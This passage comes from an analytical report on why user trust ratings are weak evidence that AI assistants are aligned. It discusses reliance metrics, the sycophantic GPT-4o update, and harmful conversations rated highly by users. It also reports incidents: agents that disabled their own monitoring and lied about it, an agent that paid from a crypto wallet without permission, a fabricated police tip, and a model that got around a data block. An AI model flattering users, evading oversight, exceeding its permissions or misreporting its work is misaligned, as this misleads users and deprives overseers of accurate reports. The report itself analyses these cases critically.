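| 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| 0.10 | 0.49 | 1.14 |

The last figure is impossible because no correlation can be higher than 1, so the reliability in the health experiment must be above 0.10. Any reliability from 0.25 to 0.80 is possible, so the relationship between trust and switching could be anywhere from moderate to strong.

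The defence is weaker for the average correlation of 0.15 in Patton's review. The corrected correlation would reach a strong 0.7 only if the behavioural measures had a reliability of about 0.05. That is very unlikely for experiments in which each person makes many decisions, because random errors partly cancel out. The formula for alpha given earlier applies to decisions as well as questionnaire items. If single decisions correlated with one another at only 0.1 on average, the reliability of the total would be 0.47 over eight decisions and 0.78 over 32.

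Noise alone probably can't explain why accuracy affected trust twice as much as it affected reliance. Random error multiplies an effect size by the square root of the measure's reliability, so the reliability of the behavioural measures would have to be as low as about 0.24 to halve the effect.

The correction also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. People who rate their trust just after acting can shift their rating to seem consistent, which would make the observed correlation too high. In the health experiment, the two problems bias the correlation in opposite directions, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

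If the defence succeeded completely, and trust predicted reliance perfectly once the noise was removed, the scores would be an excellent measure of an attitude that people act on. The bookkeeper from the first section would fit this pattern exactly, trusting the assistant fully and filing everything it produced, including the eight false matches. How closely trust predicts reliance matters for forecasting use, but it has little bearing on whether the assistant deserves to be trusted or relied on.

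### Whether behaviour is better evidence of alignment

The simplest measure of behaviour is the agreement rate, the share of decisions in which the user's final answer matches the system's. It overstates reliance because people and systems often reach the same answer separately. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, the AI system was right 73% of the time, and people in a preliminary test 70%. By the formula given earlier for independent errors, they would have agreed on about 59% of the students even if nobody had looked at the AI's predictions.

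The switch rate avoids this problem. People answer first, then see the advice, and researchers count how often they change their answer when the advice differs from it. But somebody who always switches gets the highest possible rate, whether the advice is good or bad.

In 2023, Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that account for whether the advice is right. Relative AI reliance is the share of people who switch to the right answer, among cases in which the person starts out wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is the share who keep their answer, among cases in which the person starts out right and the advice is wrong.

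Suppose that a user makes 100 yes-or-no decisions. In 40 of them, the user is wrong at first and the assistant is right, and the user switches 30 times. In 20 others, the user is right and the assistant is wrong, and the user refuses to switch 8 times. Then

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{30}{40} = 0.75 \qquad \text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{8}{20} = 0.40$$

The user follows 75% of the right advice but also 60% of the wrong advice, and so can hardly tell them apart. Taken alone, the overall switch rate of 70% (42 out of 60) would look like healthy confidence in a good assistant. Someone who switched at random 70% of the time would not do much worse. They would follow 70% of the right advice and reject 30% of the wrong advice, compared with this user's 75% and 40%.

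If the user and the assistant were both right at first in 35 of the remaining 40 decisions and both wrong in the other five, the user would end up with 30 + 8 + 35 = 73 correct answers, compared with 75 for the assistant alone. Neither a trust survey nor the agreement rate could show that the user's judgement was reducing accuracy.

These ratios are better than a trust score at showing whether people rely on a system appropriately. But researchers can compute them only for questions with known answers, which rules out much of what people ask an assistant about. They also need the user's first answer, and asking for one changes how people work. Spillner and colleagues found that asking for a first answer increased over-reliance in their task.

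Without known answers, a company could still ask users how they use the assistant. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of generative AI, describes a questionnaire by Hou and colleagues that distinguishes reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use. Thoughtless use would be a warning sign, unlike a high trust score. According to the review, a trust score alone cannot establish good judgement. But the questionnaire is still a self-report, and people who use an assistant thoughtlessly may not realise it.

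Even when the correct answers are known, the two ratios measure the user's judgement and the system's accuracy, not the system's aims. Suppose one assistant gives 20 wrong answers by mistake and another gives the same 20 on purpose. If users reject 8 of them in each case, relative self-reliance is 0.40 for both assistants. An assistant that answers every test question correctly but misreports its work elsewhere would do better than either.

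A change in the ratios could still be a useful clue. If an update left accuracy unchanged but users' relative self-reliance fell from 0.40 to 0.20, the assistant's wrong answers would have become more persuasive. Better writing might explain the drop, but it would still be a reason to check those answers for misleading arguments. A trust survey might well show the same change as an improvement.

Checking is another behaviour a company could record. Patton found that people who trusted automation more looked at it less often, with an average correlation of −0.31 across only two studies, of 35 and six people. Similarly, in the larger fact-checking experiment, people with higher trust less often said they had based their decisions on the evidence.

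It is uncertain whether trusting a system leads people to check it less or checking it leads them to trust it less. If trust does reduce checking, a rise in trust makes later ratings less informative. Users whose ratings rose from 4.8 to 5.2 would be slightly less likely to open the file, read the source or rerun the calculation, and so less likely to find anything that would lower their rating.

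## Evidence from deployed assistants and public surveys

Companies have far more users than any laboratory study has participants, and those users have real work and problems. But companies seldom know how users would have rated an honest version of the same product. Published records from deployed assistants are mostly thumbs-up ratings, transcripts and incident reports. Public surveys do ask about trust, but usually about trust in AI generally rather than in a particular assistant.

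### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has said that favourable user ratings contributed to its release of a flattering model. It released the model, an update to GPT-4o, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

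OpenAI trains its models with reward signals that rate, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

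Before the release, tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their thumbs ratings, preferences between paired answers and usage. These users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and no pre-release test measured it. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users and later called this "the wrong call".

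A thumbs-up rating records that somebody liked what they had just read, whereas a trust scale measures what they expect from the system in future. OpenAI mentions no trust questionnaire in its accounts, so it is unknown whether TIAS scores would have risen too. The experiments on sycophancy suggest that they could have risen or fallen, depending on how obvious the flattery was.

The case is still relevant to trust scores because OpenAI made the same kind of inference as the company with the rise from 4.8 to 5.2, taking users' positive responses as a sign that the update was an improvement. The thumbs ratings were an especially poor check because OpenAI had also used them in training, which is the situation Goodhart's law describes.

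Defenders of user ratings can point out that user feedback was also among the signals OpenAI monitored after the release, and that the problem was clear within two days. The company says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which fits the earlier argument that low ratings are more informative than high ones. It has since committed to blocking a launch if qualitative evidence points to a problem, even when A/B tests look good.

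### How users rate harmful conversations

Ratings of Anthropic's assistant, Claude, show a similar problem in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could lead people to believe something false, adopt moral judgements that aren't their own or act against their values. They describe such conversations as having "disempowerment potential". Their main sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025.

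One Claude model screened the conversations, and another rated the remaining ones on a four-level scale from none to severe. Over 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's, a fairly loose standard with only four levels. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

Severe cases, such as Claude confirming a delusion or inventing information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

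A change in the rate of severe cases, like the rare faults discussed earlier, would almost certainly go unnoticed in an average trust score. Suppose each user had one conversation and an update doubled the rate from 0.076% to 0.152%. If every additional user affected lowered their rating from 7 to 1, the mean would fall by 0.00076 × 6, or about 0.005 points.

Many of the affected users would not lower their ratings. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, Sharma and colleagues compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in flagged interactions with the overall share.

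| Type of interaction | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| At least moderate potential to distort beliefs, moral judgements or actions | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had judged or acted against their own values | Well below average |

Most people who had adopted a false belief still held it, so they had no reason to complain, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes. The low ratings in the last row are partly a result of the method, because the researchers identified these cases in part by expressions of regret, such as a user saying "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted. Still, the contrast is what one would expect if users give lower ratings when they recognise harm.

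Nobody saw a more careful answer to the same message, so the comparison doesn't show that people preferred the harmful replies to better ones. People discussing personal crises may also give thumbs-up ratings more readily than people debugging code, although the researchers say the pattern was consistent across subjects.

They also tested whether a preference model, which scores answers during training, would give disempowering replies higher scores. The model had been trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. On 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, selecting the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers did not change the frequency of such replies much. This counts against the idea that all training on preferences makes disempowering replies more common, but the preference model did not reliably discourage them either.

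Thumbs ratings are also hard to compare over time. In the rated sample, the rate of disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. One possibility is that better models make fewer obvious mistakes, so fewer people click the buttons to report them, and personal conversations make up more of the rated sample. The average rating could then rise without any change in how the assistant treats people who confide in it.

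### How often users question an answer

Users' ability to notice a problem depends partly on whether they check what they read. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, from 98,007 conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to release for research. In 368,644 pairs, the answer contained something checkable and the user's message engaged with it. Users asked for support for the answer or disputed it in 28.7% of these pairs, and carried on without visibly questioning it in the other 71.3%.

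A user can carry on without trusting the answer, either because they looked it up elsewhere or because they didn't care whether it was right. A language model assigned the labels, and one human reviewer agreed with 81% of a sample of its "accepting" labels. The conversations are also unlikely to be typical, because people chose to share them.

A text search found that 31.9% of the answers appealed to research, experts, reports or some other authority, but only 1.33% included a written link that users could check. In a small audit, the search was right about two-thirds of the time, which would lower the ratio of appeals to links from 24 to 1 to about 16 to 1. Some links that users saw on screen may also be missing from the records. Appeals to authority and links were almost uncorrelated (φ = 0.03, where 0 means no association), so in Schlicker and colleagues' terms, a phrase like "studies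 show" is a poor cue to whether the assistant has shown its evidence.

Users questioned answers with links more often than answers without them. Relative to carrying on, users were 1.73 times as likely to ask for support and 1.86 times as likely to dispute the answer when it included a link, after adjustment for topic, length and other factors. The links may not have caused the questioning, because users may ask for links mainly on contentious topics. But a company that treated more questioning as a sign of lower trust could penalise an assistant for showing its sources.

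Questioning was also concentrated in certain conversations. Among those with at least five relevant exchanges, the 10% with the most questioning had rates above 70%. If trust ratings were linked to these records, the ratings from such conversations would deserve more attention, because those users had at least tested some of the answers. Their questions are still a limited test, because "Are you sure?" only asks the same assistant again, and in Jones and colleagues' last experiment the chatbot never conceded when it was defending a falsehood.

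### Actions that users never see

AI agents, which carry out tasks with software and websites, can misbehave without leaving any sign in the finished work. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened safety monitoring while doing coding tasks. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one of them then denied having done so, and The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that it lied to the programmer it was working for. If that programmer had then filled in a trust questionnaire, the ratings would have reflected working code and a false assurance.

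People outside the companies often learned of such incidents much later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 cases that OpenAI had listed publicly. The majority dated from May or June, and months went by before the company found or reported them. It added four cases in mid-October, and had learned of three of them only in August or September. The table gives examples from both companies. The first is from SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* and the third from Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

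| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the company made it public | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system during a security test | January | September | 8 months |
| An OpenAI model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use | 26 June | Mid-October | 16 weeks |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police an invented tip about a murder | 18 July | 9 October | 12 weeks |
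| Two OpenAI agents weakened safety monitoring | 3 and 6 October | 20 October | 2 weeks |

Philadelphia's police department called the delay in detecting and reporting a false homicide tip from Anthropic's Claude "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

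Most of these incidents happened in tests, training or internal work, and they don't show how often customers' agents misbehave. Anthropic considers the conduct in its security tests unlikely in ordinary use, because those tests instruct Claude to carry out a cyberattack. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many tasks the agents completed. The incidents do show that this kind of misalignment exists and can go unnoticed for months.

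If users can't see a fault, a rise in their trust has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the survey provides no evidence about that fault. A rise in trust can even be evidence of worse behaviour. In one case Forlini describes, a website blocked a model from some hospital data, and the model found a way around the block. A better-behaved model would have stopped and reported that it could not finish, but someone who saw only the results might well have preferred the model that got around the block. The automated grader for that task had more information than such a user would, yet it did not consistently flag the behaviour as a problem.

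Smith and colleagues' experiment suggests that news of a hidden fault lowers trust ratings, so an AI company that searches its records and publishes what it finds may score worse than one that does neither. A fall in trust after such a report would be reasonable, but it would only reflect what the company already knew.

Users' reactions are still useful for finding visible faults. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to detect and diagnose unknown misbehaviour from users' responses. This method examines particular conversations rather than an average.

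### Different countries, similar models

The largest international survey on trust in AI suggests that people who use the same models rate them differently depending on where they live, which would mean that trust scores don't mainly reflect the systems. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 46% were willing to trust AI systems. The figure was 57% in emerging economies, 39% in advanced ones and 76% in India.

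The gap between 57% and 39% corresponds to a d of about 0.46, compared with 0.33 for the company's rise, if trust is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups of countries and people in both mean the same thing by their answers. Moving the survey from an advanced economy to an emerging one could therefore change reported trust more than the update did.

The comparison is imperfectly controlled because the survey asked about AI systems in general rather than one product, and people in China mostly use Chinese models. Models can also work better in some languages than in others, but they usually work best in English, which would tend to favour several of the advanced economies, where trust was lower. Differences in experience, expectations and confidence in institutions seem more likely than differences in the models to explain the gap in trust.

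A company's average trust rating can show a misleading rise just because its mix of users changes. Suppose users in one country rate its assistant at 4.5 and users in another rate it at 5.5. If the second country's share of users grows from 30% to 70%, the average rises from 4.8 to 5.2, although neither country's rating has changed. Reporting each country separately would reveal this.

### Measurement invariance

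Before researchers interpret a gap between countries as a difference in trust, they need to know that the questionnaire works the same way in both. This condition is called measurement invariance. In the factor model introduced earlier, a person's answer to item *i* in group *g* is

$$x_i = \tau_i^{(g)} + \lambda_i^{(g)} T + \varepsilon_i$$

where *T* is the person's trust, λ is the item's loading, and ε is noise. The new term, τ, is the intercept, the answer expected from someone whose trust is at the zero point of the scale. If the loadings are equal in groups A and B, the difference between the groups' mean answers is

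$$\bar{x}_i^{(A)} - \bar{x}_i^{(B)} = \left(\tau_i^{(A)} - \tau_i^{(B)}\right) + \lambda_i\left(\bar{T}^{(A)} - \bar{T}^{(B)}\right)$$

Only part of a difference in trust scores between countries is a difference in trust. The rest could come from a translation that makes "reliable" sound weaker, or from a local habit of agreeing with statements in surveys.

Researchers test for invariance in steps. They first check whether the same items group together in each country (configural invariance), then whether the loadings are equal (metric invariance), and then whether the intercepts are equal (scalar invariance). At each later step, they commonly accept the stricter model if the CFI, the measure of fit described earlier, drops by no more than 0.01. With metric invariance, researchers can compare how trust relates to other things, such as use, across countries, but comparing average trust also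 requires scalar invariance.

Scharowski and colleagues' advice to score trust and distrust separately on the TIAS is sound in general, but it removes the single score's protection against differences in how readily people agree with statements. Suppose people in two countries trust an assistant equally, but those in the first agree half a point more with every statement, favourable or not. Their average on the seven trust items will be 0.5 points higher. On the single 12-item score, reversing the five unfavourable items cancels most of the effect, and the gap is (7 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.5) / 12, or about 0.08. A company that uses separate scores should check whether both are higher in the same country, which would suggest a habit of agreeing.

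A gap in reported trust between countries would not be evidence about alignment even with full invariance, where the questionnaire works identically everywhere. If Indians still reported more trust than Finns in the same model, the difference would be in how far people trust the model, not in the model itself. Without invariance, the two groups might not differ in trust at all.

Comparing scores over time also requires invariance. An assistant that used to answer questions may now edit files and send messages, so "The system is reliable" covers more than it did, and a user who gives the same answer as last year may be judging the assistant by a stricter standard. The company could test its own questionnaire for invariance, but it could not test a single question, because the test compares each item with the others.

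### Trust while models improved

AI models have become much more capable over the past few years, but trust has not simply risen with capability. The KPMG and Melbourne researchers compared responses from 17 countries with those from their own 2022 survey, conducted before ChatGPT was released. Willingness to rely on AI systems had fallen from 52% to 43%, and the share of people who felt worried had risen from 49% to 62%, even as adoption increased.

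Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asks developers every year about AI tools. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. Pew's results give an idea of the public mood, though concern about AI is not the opposite of trust in a particular assistant.

| Survey result | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
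|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow: use AI tools or plan to | 70% | 76% | 84% |
| Stack Overflow: trust the accuracy of their output | 42% | 43% | 33% |
| Stack Overflow: distrust it | 27% | 31% | 46% |
| Pew: have ever used ChatGPT | 18% | 23% | 34% |
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI | 52% | 51% | 50% |

Among the developers, trust fell by ten points between 2024 and 2025 while use went up. In the Pew series, concern was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, jumped in 2023, and then hardly moved while ChatGPT use nearly doubled. Public concern seems to have risen when chatbots became famous, not with each new generation of models.

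Another survey of software professionals, by Google's DORA research programme, found the opposite trend. The share with little or no trust in AI-generated code fell from about 39% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The two surveys recruit different people and word their questions differently, so both results may be correct. Someone could therefore cite survey data from the same period to argue either that developers were gaining trust in AI or that they were losing it.

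The Stack Overflow and KPMG figures show that trust can fall while competence clearly improves, even though users should notice gains in competence more easily than gains in alignment. The fall in trust does not show that alignment got worse. New users may have been more sceptical than the enthusiasts who came first. Developers who gave AI tools harder work would have seen more failures, and some people who trusted early chatbots too much may have become better calibrated.

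### What public surveys can measure

These surveys are valuable for measuring public attitudes to AI. A government that wants to know whether people will accept AI in hospitals or want it regulated has to ask them, and 70% of respondents in the KPMG and Melbourne study thought regulation was necessary. Population surveys also include people who have stopped using a product or never started. A company's own surveys can miss users who left because they distrusted the product, which can inflate its trust scores.

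Surveys can also record perceived harm. About two in five people in the 47 countries said they had experienced or seen negative effects from AI. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 66% of developers were frustrated by AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite". That complaint is mainly about competence, but researchers could also ask whether an AI tool had done something without permission or misreported its own work. The answers would give a rough minimum for how often people notice such conduct, but they would miss conduct that users hadn't discovered. For example, the programmer whose agent denied removing its monitor would have answered no until somebody checked the logs.
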